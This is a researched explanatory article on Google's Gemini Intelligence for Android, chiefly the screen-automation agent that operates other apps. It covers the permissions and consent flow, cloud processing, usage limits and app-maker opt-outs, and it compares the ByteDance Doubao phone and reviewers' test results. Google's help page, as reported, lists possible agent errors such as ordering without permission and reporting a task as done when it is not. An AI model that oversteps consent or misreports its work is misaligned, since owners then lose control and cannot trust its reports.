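# Gemini Intelligence: Google's AI agent features for Android phones

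## What Google announced on 12 May 2026

Gemini Intelligence is a set of AI features for high-end phones that run Android, Google's operating system, which Samsung, Motorola and other manufacturers install on their devices. Its best-known feature lets Gemini, Google's AI assistant, operate other apps for the phone's owner. For example, it can open a food-delivery app, find the last order and put the same dishes in the basket. Google announced the features on 12 May 2026 at The Android Show: I/O Edition, a presentation of about 40 minutes streamed on YouTube. The show came a week before Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, so that Android would not have to compete for attention with news about search and cloud computing (Manila Bulletin, 2026).

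Sameer Samat, who heads the Android ecosystem at Google, claimed in the keynote that the company was transforming Android "from an operating system into an intelligence system" (quoted in Gulf News, *Google is shifting from assistant-style AI to autonomous agents that execute tasks*). An operating system manages the hardware and runs apps, but the owner has to choose an app and work through its screens. Samat's intelligence system would also understand the context, anticipate what the owner needs and get it done. The phrase is a slogan with no technical definition. Android is still an operating system, and the announcement added new features to it.

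The official list comes from Brooks (2026), in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, the announcement that Google published that day. It has six parts:

- Screen automation: Gemini carries out a task in another company's app by reading the screen and tapping, swiping and typing, and leaves the final confirmation to the owner.
- Gemini in Chrome: an assistant in the phone's web browser summarizes and compares pages, and its "auto browse" function does chores on websites, such as booking an appointment.
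- Form filling: Autofill with Google, which already completes simple fields, can draw on the owner's connected apps to complete more of them, if the owner opts in.
- Rambler: a dictation feature in Gboard, Google's keyboard, turns loose speech into a concise written message.
- Create My Widget: Gemini builds a widget, a small information panel for the home screen, from a description in ordinary words.
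- A new visual design: the features share a look that extends Material 3 Expressive, Google's existing design style, with animations that should distract less.

Few features on Brooks's list act before the owner asks. *Android's Agentic Future*, Google's companion post on security, states that Gemini starts to automate a task only when the owner tells it to, so Gulf News was wrong about screen automation when it wrote that the software acts without waiting for prompts. The post gives one example of AI that works in the background unasked, a suggestion feature named Magic Cue, which is not on the list.

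Google said the features would arrive in waves, first on the latest Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel phones in the summer of 2026, then on watches, cars, glasses and laptops later in the year. Gemini in Chrome was due in late June. Some of the later devices had not yet been released. Google's event page, *The Android Show* (2026), gave the glasses an expected launch later in 2026, and Google had only just unveiled the Googlebook, its new category of laptops, at the same show. Kantra (2026), in *Android's new Gemini AI acts on your behalf. Here's the catch*, found Google "deliberately vague" about which features would reach which devices, and when. Google confirmed to heise online, for its article *Google introduces Gemini Intelligence for Android*, that the AI functions would come to Germany, but gave no date.

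One reason for the vagueness is that Gemini Intelligence is a brand more than a product. In *The Android Show 2026*, an analyst's note from the day of the event, Weinbach (2026) described it as a public label for a changing set of premium features that Google and the phone manufacturers can build towards. The rollout fits that description. The Pixel 10 was among the first phones to get screen automation, but Google did not extend Gemini Intelligence to it until 10 November, as Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence*. Weinbach also advised against treating the label as a rigid hardware checklist, which fits later events less well. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* that by late August, Rambler and Create My Widget increasingly depended on newer hardware.

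### Gemini, agents and the cloud

Google uses the name Gemini for both an assistant and the family of AI models behind it. Android owners can open the assistant with a long press of the power button, then speak or type to it. The models are large neural networks trained on a great deal of text, images and other data to produce answers or choose actions. They differ in size and in where they run, but the assistant looks the same whichever model it uses.

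An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, rather than only answering questions. If a user needs to get to the airport, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens a ride app, enters the destination, picks one of the offers and stops at the button that books the car. It has to look at the result of each action before choosing the next, so an early misreading can spoil the later steps. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* classed Gemini Intelligence among "computer use agents", programs such as Claude Cowork that operate a computer for the user, and described it as one for phones.

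Mistakes also do more harm once software can act. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists possible errors, including tapping the wrong button, ordering something without permission and reporting a task as done when it is not. The page makes the user responsible for all of them. Weinbach expected people to tolerate an imperfect chatbot far more readily than an assistant that makes mistakes when filling shopping carts and forms.

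The remaining distinction is between on-device and cloud models. An on-device model, such as those in Google's Gemini Nano family, runs on the phone's own processor. It can work without a connection, and what the owner says or shows it need not leave the phone, but it has to be small enough for the phone's memory and battery. With a cloud model, the phone sends the data to a company's servers, where a larger model processes it and sends back the result. The larger model is more capable, but the user has to trust the company with the data.

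Gemini Intelligence uses Gemini Nano, which runs on the phone, when the simpler model will do, and Gemini in the cloud when a request needs more power, according to Android Authority's *Google's making its biggest push yet for putting Gemini to work* (2026). Google would not say which features run where. Kantra reported that the company promised only "whichever combination of technologies delivers the highest quality experience" in a private and secure way at its briefing. She took this to mean that some processing happens on the phone and some on Google's servers, and that the split varies by feature.

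Gemini Intelligence, and screen automation in particular, is still described as "on-device". eWeek's *Google Expands Gemini on Android and Pixel With App-Running AI Feature* called the first version a step into "the on-device agent era". The app that Gemini operates does run on the phone, in what Google's help page calls an "on-device virtual phone environment", a second screen that exists only in software. The model that decides where to tap may run elsewhere. When Google first showed the feature, *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26* (Brooks, 2026) credited the new functions to the Gemini 3 series of models but did not claim that those models ran on the phone. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gemini takes screenshots during automation and that trained reviewers look at screenshots if the user has left the Keep activity setting on, so the screenshots they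 review must leave the phone.

Brooks's February post describes Scam Detection, which warns Galaxy S26 owners during suspicious calls. A Gemini model analyzes the call entirely on the phone, and Google receives neither the audio nor a transcript. Google did not say the same about Gemini Intelligence as a whole.

Some features rely on Private AI Compute, which lets a phone use Google's larger cloud models inside a secure hardware environment, where the data should be inaccessible even to Google. Google compared the privacy of this arrangement to "running AI on your device", according to Android Authority, but the computing still takes place in a data center. Google's security post lists Private AI Compute among the protections for proactive features like Magic Cue, but not for screen automation.

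### What was new in May

Google had previewed screen automation eleven weeks before the show, on 25 February 2026, the day Samsung presented the Galaxy S26. It was a beta feature of the Gemini app for that phone and for the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Pixel 10 Pro XL. It was limited to adults in the United States and Korea, and to selected apps for food delivery, groceries and rides. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) gave the examples of booking a ride home and reordering a meal on DoorDash. The feature already had the safeguards that Google stressed in May: the owner starts each task, can watch it through a notification, and can step in or stop it. Google was also already using its May slogan in February, when Brooks wrote that the company was moving Android from an operating system into an "intelligent system".

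On the day of the preview, Google had also told developers in *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) that it wanted to bring these functions to more users and manufacturers with Android 17, the next version of the operating system. McCullough described two ways for an assistant to use an app. Screen automation requires no work from the app's developer, while AppFunctions is an interface through which an app offers named functions for an assistant to call directly. Samsung's photo gallery already used AppFunctions, so a Galaxy S26 owner could ask Gemini for pictures of their cat and see them without opening the gallery.

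The May announcement therefore expanded an existing feature. Google's new examples went beyond meals and rides to include reserving a front-row bike in a spin class, or finding a course syllabus in Gmail and putting the books in a shopping cart. Gemini would also use what was on the screen or in a photograph as part of a request. A user could hold the power button while viewing a grocery list and ask Gemini to add every item to a shopping cart, or photograph a travel brochure and ask for a similar tour on Expedia for six people. *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026), a second post aimed at developers, added that automation would expand to foldable phones, watches, cars and glasses.

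Google also said that it had improved the quality. Ars Technica's *Android is getting a big AI overhaul in 2026* (2026) called the first version "very frustrating" at launch. Brooks wrote of months of fine-tuning on popular food and ride apps, and Engadget reported that it took five months. Five months before the show was December, so the work began before the public preview and was still under way when people used the product in February.

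The other features were a mix of new and existing ones. Rambler was new, though Gboard had long turned speech into text. Create My Widget was new for Google, but heise online said the phone maker Nothing already offered something similar. Form filling extended an existing function in Android and Chrome, and auto browse was already in Chrome before Google promised it for Android.

The goal behind screen automation is older than any of these. Google Assistant, Gemini's predecessor on Android phones, had a feature called Shortcuts that let users set up a spoken command to call an Uber. Fast Company Middle East complained that early versions of Gemini lacked it. Weinbach writes that for years voice assistants remained "mostly command interfaces" that answered questions, set timers, sent messages, played music and triggered a narrow range of actions in apps. The errands on offer have hardly changed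 since, and Google's help page still suggests booking a ride to the airport and reordering a coffee. The word "finally" in the headline of Android Authority's *Gemini on Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 can finally control other apps* (2026) suggests some impatience. Allison Johnson, who reviewed the February version in *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, wrote that she had never before seen a true AI assistant at work on a phone outside a keynote.

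Earlier assistants sent fixed commands, so they could do only what somebody had connected in advance, app by app and action by action. Screen automation needs no code from the app's developer because Gemini uses the same buttons as a person, but the model has to read each screen correctly. Engadget doubted that many people would use it, arguing that two decades of design have made most apps easy, that calling an Uber takes little thought, and that few people will give an inconsistent agent a second try.

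## Screen automation: how Gemini operates other apps

Brooks's grocery list example from May covers most of what screen automation involves. A user with the list open in her notes app holds down the power button and asks Gemini to fill a shopping cart. Gemini has to read the list, choose how to access a store's app, find each product, add it to the cart and stop before payment.

The long press opens Gemini over whatever is on the owner's screen, so she does not have to copy the list. Before Gemini uses the store's app, it may ask for missing details, such as a drink size or a store location, two examples from Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*. It may also draw up a plan, which the owner can confirm or correct by typing changes.

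Gemini then chooses between a direct link to the service and screen automation. Google calls such a link a Connected App, and according to its help page, Gemini uses the link whenever the link can do the job. *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search* (Li, 2026) reported that Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, already has one. If that link can fill a cart, Gemini doesn't need to open the Instacart app. For stores without a link, Gemini uses screen automation to work through the app's own screens.

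### Opening a session

Screen automation uses Computer Control, an Android framework that lets one app open and operate others. Google's developer guide, *Android Computer Control*, describes the procedure. In March, a developer who publishes as utzcoz (2026) added many details from Android's public source code, though Google may have changed some of them since.

To operate other apps, an assistant first needs the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission. Android reserves it for assistants that the manufacturer installed before selling the phone, whereas any app can ask the owner for permission to use the camera. Android also checks the developer's signing certificate. In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found only the Google app, which contains Gemini, on the permission's settings page. An assistant that the owner downloads from another company cannot get the permission, an exclusion that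 the European Union has since taken up.

Once it has the permission, the assistant requests a session from Android and lists up to six apps, which it must operate one after another. Google's guide allows one active session at a time, while the code that utzcoz read in March allowed five, so Google seems to have tightened the limit. Android does not start a session while the phone is locked.

Android then asks for the owner's consent in its own dialog, which Gemini cannot skip or reword. The owner can allow the session once, always allow such sessions, or refuse. According to utzcoz's description of the code, "always allow" lets the assistant open later sessions without asking again. The owner can change this choice in Gemini's settings to always allow, ask every time, or refuse. In the version 9to5Google saw, the default was to ask every time.

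If she agrees, Android creates the software-only second screen, called a virtual display, and starts the grocery app on it. Google compares this to casting, in which a phone sends an app's picture to a television. The real screen stays free, so she can read her mail while Gemini shops. Android gives the virtual display a simulated touchscreen, keyboard and directional pad. It also turns off animations and hides the on-screen keyboard, because these would get in the way of a program that works from still pictures.

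The app on the virtual display is the owner's installed copy, with her account, saved address and past orders. Gemini can reorder last week's groceries without having the list beforehand, because the app stores it.

Google promised in February that Gemini could reach only limited apps, "and not the rest of your device". The code that utzcoz read had two ways of enforcing such a limit. A strict mode allows only the apps that the assistant named for the session. An older mode allows every app except the Android component that grants permissions. Both modes at least prevent an assistant from using simulated taps to grant itself new permissions.

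### Screenshot, decision, tap

Once the app is open, Gemini works in a loop. It takes a screenshot of the virtual display, and a model uses it to choose the next action. Computer Control carries out that action as if someone had touched the screen, and Gemini takes another screenshot to check the result. For the first item on the grocery list, this might mean tapping the search field, typing "oat milk", reading the results, tapping one of them, choosing a size and adding it to the cart. Gemini then does the same for each remaining item.

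The assistant has a small set of actions, which utzcoz lists as taps, long presses, swipes, text entry, going back and opening an app. A tap is a press and release at a point the assistant specifies by its coordinates. For a swipe, Android moves the simulated finger in eleven steps, 50 milliseconds apart, slowing towards the end as a person would. The assistant can enter text directly into a field, without individual key presses.

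Timing is harder, because a screenshot of a half-loaded page can mislead the model. In the March code, Android waited for a fixed period before reporting the screen as stable: two seconds after a tap or text entry, two and a half after a swipe or long press, and three after opening an app. Any new action restarted the wait. The programmers had marked this method as temporary. If Gemini waits for that report after every tap, filling a cart in 40 taps involves 80 seconds of waiting, plus the model's processing time. Fixed waits like these are probably one reason testers found the feature slow.

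Gemini can handle screens that nobody prepared it for. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) described an order he placed in November through Zomato, an Indian food-delivery app, on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Gemini ran into a screen for switching the app to dark mode, exited it, searched for the restaurant, picked the dish and the right portion size, and added it to the cart with a free dessert. It then asked him to make the payment himself.

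The owner can watch the automation or ignore it. Tapping "View progress" in the notification opens a small live view of the virtual display. According to Li in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, a line of text above two buttons explains the current step, for example "Setting the pickup time". One button stops the task. The other, "Take control", makes the view interactive, so Android passes the owner's touches to the app. Computer Control can also move the app from the virtual display to the phone's real screen.

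Once the groceries are in the cart, Gemini stops and leaves the owner to check them and place the order. It is also designed to hand over control earlier if the app asks for a password or payment details. If the owner does nothing, the groceries may stay in the cart.

### What runs on the phone and what runs in the cloud

The grocery app, the virtual display and the simulated touchscreen are all on the phone, but the processing that controls them happens in Google's data centers. Li reported in February that the cloud processes what happens on the virtual screen. Li's March article, *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*, specifies that this processing determines where the phone scrolls, taps and types.

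The loop therefore runs through Google's servers. The phone sends them what is on the virtual display and gets back an instruction, such as a tap on a certain spot. Gemini could not fill the cart without a connection, even if the store's app worked offline. Anything the app displays during the task, including a home address or an order history, can also leave the phone.

Gemini Agent, a separate Google product, also carries out multi-step tasks, but it runs entirely in the cloud, using a web browser there instead of the apps on the owner's phone. In March, only subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use it.

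Google credited the Gemini 3 series in general in February, but it has not named the model that makes the decisions in screen automation. *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in June Google built computer use, the ability to read a screen and operate it, into Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers previously needed a dedicated Gemini 2.5 model to build such an agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore a plausible candidate for the phone feature, but this is only a guess, and Google released the ability to developers and business customers.

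### Daily limits

Running a large model at every step costs money, which is probably why Google rations the feature. These were the limits that Li reported in March, with the price of each plan:

| Plan | Price per month | Screen automation requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | none | 5 |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 | 12 |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 20 |
| Google AI Ultra | $249.99 | 120 |

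A request is a whole task, such as booking a ride, not a single tap. Five requests a day would cover most people's taxis and takeaway meals, but would not be enough for someone who wanted to hand over every errand. Gemini can also handle only a limited number of tasks at the same time.

Google's own limits page had the same four figures in April, and in late May Google still listed 5, 12 and 20 for the three lower plans. The current limits are less certain, because Google overhauled how it measures Gemini use across all its plans during the summer and does not appear to have published a figure for screen automation since. Google also reserves the right to change the limits. Its help page was already inconsistent in June, when it described a daily limit but also said Gemini would tell users how many requests they had left "for the month".

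### Faster ways into an app

Operating an app through its screens is the most general way for Gemini to use it, but also the clumsiest. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* (2026) criticizes such agents for needing trial and error even to find the cart button. Google offers app makers several ways to let Gemini use their apps without navigating the screens.

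Connected Apps are the most established. The owner links a service to Gemini, which can then exchange information with it directly, for example to book a restaurant table through OpenTable. In August Google's help pages listed 41 services, most available only in the United States and in English (PPC Land, 2026). Google named 13 more that month. By late October there were more than 50, according to *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026).

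On 28 October Google opened the program to more developers. Mistry and Lowe (2026), in *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place*, announced a platform where developers can build and track apps for Gemini and Google Search. The preview began with US-based developers. According to Vaculík (2026), in *Nová éra AI v Androidu*, a report in Czech, they must apply, choose whether to offer their app in Gemini, Search or both, and pass testing and get approval.

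Southern (2026) noted in *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini* that Google's policy also bars misleading descriptions meant to get an app picked. The rule addresses a new kind of competition, in which developers want a model to choose their service. A person chooses a grocery service by its name, prices or place in search results, but a model choosing for her relies on what each service has written about itself, which gives developers a reason to exaggerate.

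These links use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program describe its functions to an AI model and run them on request. Vaculík explains that developers can choose between two versions. In the first, the app's maker runs an MCP server in the cloud, linked to its own systems. Gemini connects to that server and doesn't use the copy of the app on the phone. Google's developer guide, *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, presents this as a good option for companies that want to cover platforms besides Android.

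The second version is AppFunctions, which brings the same idea onto the phone. *Build intelligent Android apps* (Weiss, 2026) demonstrates it with JetPacker, a travel planner that Google built as an example. The developer picks jobs that take a person many taps, such as logging an expense, and writes a function for each. A label in the code marks the function as available to assistants, and a comment explains what it does and what information it needs. Android collects these descriptions in a registry on the phone.

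A traveler might then tell Gemini, "Add a five-dollar coffee expense to my Paris trip." The model finds two suitable functions in the registry. It uses the first to search for the trip and get its identification number, and the second to add a five-dollar expense under that number. JetPacker never appears on the screen. The model has only a description of each function, so Weiss warns developers that the clarity of their wording directly affects how accurately the agent acts.

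Similarly, a grocery app could offer a function that adds a product to the cart. Gemini might then need only one or two calls per item, while screen automation needs a search, a look at the results and several taps. A function also has fixed inputs and outputs, whereas a redesigned screen can cause errors in an agent that relies on the screen's appearance. utzcoz rates AppFunctions as faster and more reliable for these reasons.

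The drawback is that the owner has no live view in which she might notice that Gemini has picked the wrong product. Android Authority worried about this lack of manual checks. According to utzcoz, Android instead keeps a record of each call for seven days, and before each call it checks that the assistant has permission, that the developer has left the function switched on and, on work phones, that the employer allows it.

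AppFunctions is also still at an early stage. Google offered it as an experimental preview in May, according to its *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences*, and the library that Weiss used in July was an alpha version. In February, Google showcased AppFunctions with Samsung's photo gallery and told developers that Gemini could already use it with calendar, notes and to-do apps from several manufacturers.

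| Route | What Gemini uses | Where the action takes place | What the app's maker has to do | Who is in control, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | The maker's online service | On the maker's servers | Run a server and describe its functions | The app's maker |
| AppFunctions | Named functions inside the app | On the phone | Write and describe the functions | The app's maker |
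| Computer Control | The app's screens | On the phone, with decisions from the cloud | Nothing | The preinstalled assistant |

Gemini tries Connected Apps before screen automation. If the right service is available but the phone's owner has not linked it, Gemini offers to link it. According to Google's help page, screen automation does not work on apps that are available as Connected Apps. Screen automation also comes after AppFunctions, and InfoQ (2026) described it in March as the fallback for apps that offer no functions. Google has not published an order of preference between Connected Apps and AppFunctions, and the two have overlapped since October because developers can use AppFunctions to build Connected Apps.

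### Can an app refuse?

Google is pitching Computer Control to app makers as a source of customers, and McCullough promised them "high-intent traffic" without any code or major engineering work. This is attractive to a café chain or a taxi service, since a person who asks Gemini for a latte or a ride has already decided to buy one. Google argued in February that success for apps was shifting from getting people to open them to getting people's tasks done.

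That suits companies that earn money when a task is complete. Many apps also earn from the visit itself, by showing advertisements, recommendations or special offers, which have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cart. Android Authority also raised the concern that apps could become background utilities. If people stop caring which service completes a task, developers have less reason to make theirs distinctive.

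Google's documentation describes no way for developers to opt their apps out of automation. According to Google's guide, the phone's owner grants Gemini permission to operate an app, and the assistant may limit which apps it automates. Android's source code, in a copy hosted by the e Foundation, sets two conditions for a target app, neither of which is the developer's consent: the phone's owner must be able to open the app in the normal way, and the app must not be the component that grants permissions.

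Google recommends several tools that Android developers can use to protect what is on their screens, including FLAG_SECURE, which normally keeps a screen out of screenshots. Android 16 added a defense against malicious apps that misuse accessibility functions to read the screen and inject touches. The Computer Control guide mentions neither, so it is unclear whether they would stop Gemini. They might also hide a screen from legitimate software that an app's customers rely on.

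The one indirect way for a company to stop Gemini from operating its app's screens is to build a link to Gemini, because screen automation does not work on Connected Apps. The app still works with Gemini, but the company decides what Gemini may do. However, the company has to do the engineering work that Computer Control was supposed to save it, and it needs Google's approval.

In practice, Google decides which apps Gemini may operate. Siddiqui found that Google's servers send Android 17 phones a list of permitted apps. Each entry pairs the app's name with the certificate of its official version in Google's Play Store, which excludes imitations. The feature began in March with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July Google said there were more than 40 but did not publish the full list. On 12 November Siddiqui counted 114, eight more than two days earlier,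 and a test version of Android had another 20.

An app can be on the list and still not work with Gemini. The list includes Microsoft Word and Outlook, which Gemini could not yet operate directly, and restaurant chains in Australia and Canada, where Google had not launched the feature. However, Gemini could not operate apps that were missing from the list. In India, it could order from Zomato and from Blinkit, a grocery delivery service, but not from their unlisted rivals Swiggy and Zepto.

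The Indian case suggests that many app makers may worry more about being left out than about refusing Gemini. If Gemini can fill a cart at one grocery service but not at its competitor, the competitor loses customers who shop by voice. Google could presumably remove an app whose maker objects, but its guide doesn't explain how to ask to join or leave the list.

### The Doubao phone

App makers in China had already found another way to refuse this kind of agent. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan (about $495) phone with a built-in agent called Doubao Mobile Assistant. Like Gemini, Doubao took a spoken request and tapped through other companies' apps to carry it out.

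Resistance began within days. By 3 December, users were reporting that WeChat, a messaging app central to daily life in China, had logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it, with a message about an "abnormality in the login environment". The apps of two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users to disable the assistant before continuing (Yicai Global, *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*). Several Alibaba apps, including the shopping app Taobao, then reportedly blocked logins from the phone too (Pandaily, *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch*, 2025).

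The motives are disputed. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone, but Caixin Global (2025) saw an effort by the company to keep control of its large mobile ecosystem. A technical explanation is also possible, and both may be true. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), said Doubao simulated screen taps, which set off the apps' security controls. Criminals who take over a phone can also simulate taps, and a bank's app can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief.

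ByteDance quickly backed down, announcing on 6 December that it would suspend Doubao's use of financial apps and stop the phone from collecting rewards that apps offer people for daily activity (Tech Edition, 2025). A phone that collects these rewards automatically has an unfair advantage over people who tap for themselves. It then restricted the use of games as well.

Doubao and Computer Control are both preinstalled assistants with privileges that ordinary apps lack, and both can operate apps without needing their makers' consent. Lawfare described the wide debate that followed in China and elsewhere about the "expansive permissions" such agents need. Google has been more cautious in its choice of apps. Doubao's users tried it on messaging and banking apps from the start, while Google began with food and ride apps, whose makers gain from every completed order, and it leaves payment to the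 phone's owner. Google also told developers in February that it was working with a small set of them, so at least some knew about the feature in advance.

An app can resist an agent even if the operating system gives it no formal right to. WeChat logged Doubao's users out without needing a setting in Android. It is less clear that an American company would do the same to Gemini. The Nubia M153 was a limited edition, so WeChat annoyed few people. A delivery service that locked out Gemini would turn away orders from owners of Samsung's and Google's flagship phones, while its competitors kept accepting them.

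## How well screen automation worked in testers' hands

Johnson, who reviews phones for The Verge, asked Gemini to order her dinner through Uber Eats on a Saturday night in March 2026, and the job took about nine minutes. She wanted a chicken teriyaki combo plate. The menu offered the chicken in half portions, so Gemini correctly added two. It then struggled to find a side of greens that was in plain view near the top of the screen, which she found excruciating to watch. It also took a couple of wrong turns but recovered without her help.

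She tested the feature for five days on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and a Pixel 10 Pro. The finished orders needed very few changes, and Gemini never went past the confirmation step on its own. A couple of tasks failed, usually within the first minute or two, because something in the app needed her attention. In one case the app needed permission to use her location, and in another the delivery address was still in Nevada, where she had last used the app. Gemini explained such failures poorly, so she had to find the cause herself, but the task worked once she fixed the problem and started again.

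In the test that impressed her most, she put a pretend flight to San Francisco in her calendar for the next day and asked Gemini for an Uber that would get her to the airport in time. Gemini needed some guidance to find the flight, then suggested leaving at 11:30 or 11:45 for a 1:45 departure. After she picked a time, it set up the ride in about three minutes.

Johnson's first report, *Gemini’s task automation is here and it’s wild*, covers two simpler tasks on the S26 Ultra. When she asked for a ride to the airport, Gemini checked which airport she meant. It skipped Uber's question about the airline, which did no harm because her local airport has a single terminal. When she asked for a coffee and a croissant from Starbucks, it scrolled through the hot drinks for a long time before it found a flat white. It chose to have the croissant warmed without asking her, and she agreed with the choice.

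Other reviewers had Gemini place short orders in March with little trouble. Tom's Guide's *I just asked Gemini on the Galaxy S26 to order Dunkin' Donuts* describes a single spoken request for a large coffee with skim milk and banana syrup, plus a glazed donut, through DoorDash. Gemini got the order right in about two and a half minutes. The reviewer guessed he could have placed it himself in under 30 seconds.

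In Android Central's *Holy crap! The Galaxy S26 Ultra just ordered dinner and tea*, the reviewer tried to make Gemini fail by requesting a "Medicine Ball" from Starbucks, customers' nickname for a honey, citrus and mint tea. Gemini found the right drink under its official name. When the reviewer forgot to give the size and the store, Gemini prompted for them. Gemini could not book an Uber with more than one stop.

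9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out* reports that Gemini ordered a chicken sandwich from Popeyes on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and skipped the pages where Uber Eats offers extras. The worst malfunction that month came in another test, when the live preview of the task filled the whole screen and would not close, so the tester had to force the phone to restart.

Samsung's help page, *Gemini multi-app function not working properly on Galaxy S26*, warns that the feature can be slow or fail because it depends on servers, but says a second try often succeeds. It also sensibly advises customers to name the app, the store and the product for faster and more accurate results, though this leaves them with some of the work.

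### From the Galaxy Z Fold 8 to the Pixel 11

In July a reviewer tried the feature on a Galaxy Z Fold 8, Samsung's new foldable phone, before its release. He could not install apps, so he used Expedia, which was already on the phone, and asked Gemini for a flight from London Heathrow to Dublin a week later. He made more than 20 attempts, and the automation often worked, according to 9to5Google's *I briefly tried Gemini Intelligence*. When he left out the date, Gemini sometimes replied with text about prices and airlines instead of opening Expedia. At other times it opened the app without a date, and he could not work out why.

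Gemini picked a flight without asking at any point which airline or departure time he preferred. He considered this a serious omission on a site that may offer thousands of flights, and thought a human assistant would have asked. He could correct the choice and let Gemini carry on, but he had to take over anyway when Expedia required the passenger's details.

He also noticed that Gemini took control without asking him to confirm, although Android is supposed to show a consent dialog unless the owner has chosen "always allow". Somebody may have chosen that option before he got the phone, or the unfinished software may have behaved differently. He acknowledged that a pre-release phone was not a fair sample of the full product.

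The Pixel 11 Pro reached reviewers in August. 9to5Google's *Pixel 11 Pro Initial Review* (2026) describes a week with the phone. The reviewer mainly wanted automation for calling cars, but he still typed the requests himself because he was usually in a hurry and Gemini was too slow. He preferred a smaller feature. When he opened a ride app after looking at a place in Google Maps, the phone let him enter the address with one tap. This removes the tedious part of the task and leaves the rest to the user, who is faster than Gemini.

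The most careful timing comes from Gizmodo's *Google Pixel 11 Pro and 11 Pro XL Review*. The reviewer asked Gemini to buy milk, pasta, beans, red chili flakes and Cheerios from Walmart, and it put all five in the cart in 2 minutes and 39 seconds. Doing the same job himself took him just under half as long. Across three tests of the request, Gemini chose different brands at different prices. It always got the Cheerios right, since he had named the brand, but the box size varied, and the price varied with it. Ordering an Uber to the Empire State Building through Gemini also took longer than doing it by hand, though he thought Gemini handled the task better than it had on the Galaxy S26 Ultra.

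### Uber, Blinkit and Zomato in November

By late November the Pixel 10 had the expanded feature in India, Japan and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Android Authority, 27 November), Singh (2026) tried it with Uber and two Indian delivery apps. He asked for ride options to the airport and whether the prices were unusually high. Gemini went through the app, listed the prices of the different vehicles and said that none included a surcharge for high demand.

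He then asked it to add groceries to his cart on Blinkit and to repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier on Zomato. He was satisfied after some back-and-forth. *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the test, lists what went wrong. When asked to reorder the coffee, Gemini put everything from the old order in the cart. It swiped too far on a time wheel while choosing a delivery slot. It also picked some wrong groceries and substitutes that Singh did not want, until he told it to go by what he usually bought.

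The coffee mistake is awkward for Google because its own help page lists "Reorder my last coffee" as an example request. A likely cause is the reorder button in many food apps, which refills the cart with a complete past order, including any lunch bought with the coffee. Earlier that month, Siddiqui's Zomato order on a Galaxy S26 Ultra had gone smoothly, but he had asked for a particular dish.

Correcting a mistake may also be harder on the Pixel 10. 林 reports that, as of 28 November, Google's help page said the phone did not yet support the "Take control" button. The owner could only stop the task and fix the cart in the app. But Singh described taking over from the preview as an option, so either the page or his description may have been out of date.

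Google's own services worked perfectly through their direct links to Gemini, but among other companies' apps, he found the ones that Gemini operated through the screen less frustrating than the ones with links. This goes against the usual engineering advice, which is to use a direct link instead of the screen wherever one exists. One possible reason is that a link can do only what the company has built into it, while through the screen Gemini can do most of what a customer can.

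### When slowness matters

Every reviewer who compared Gemini's speed with a person's found Gemini slower. The tasks differed too much from one another to show whether Gemini got faster between March and August.

| Reviewer | Task | Gemini's time | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Teriyaki dinner on Uber Eats | About 9 minutes | Not timed |
| Johnson | Uber for the next day, once she had chosen a time | About 3 minutes | Not timed |
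| Tom's Guide | Coffee and donut on DoorDash | About 2.5 minutes | Under 30 seconds (a guess) |
| 9to5Google | Flight search on Expedia | Up to a couple of minutes | "Probably" faster |
| Gizmodo | Five groceries from Walmart | 2 minutes 39 seconds | Just under half that (timed) |

These times measure how long the task took, but owners may care more about how long it kept them busy. Google (2026) promises that they can use other apps or close the phone while Gemini works, and that it will notify them when the task is ready for review. Johnson pointed out that this leaves time to check again that a passport is packed.

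In Gizmodo's test, adding groceries to the cart by hand took a little under 80 seconds of full attention. Gemini took twice as long, but it could still save the user effort. If speaking the list took 15 seconds and checking the cart took 30, she would be busy for only 45 seconds. Swapping two wrong brands, at 20 seconds each, would wipe out that saving. The speaking, checking and swapping times are only illustrative, because none of the reviewers timed the speaking and checking, which would have been a better test of whether the feature saves effort.

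Working in the background doesn't help when the owner needs the result immediately. A driver sets out only after the owner confirms the ride, so if Gemini takes three minutes to prepare the request, the car comes about three minutes later. That delay doesn't matter for a ride booked a day ahead, as Johnson's airport ride was. Nine minutes to order dinner is tolerable for someone who plans to eat in an hour, but not for someone who is already hungry or whose restaurant is about to close.

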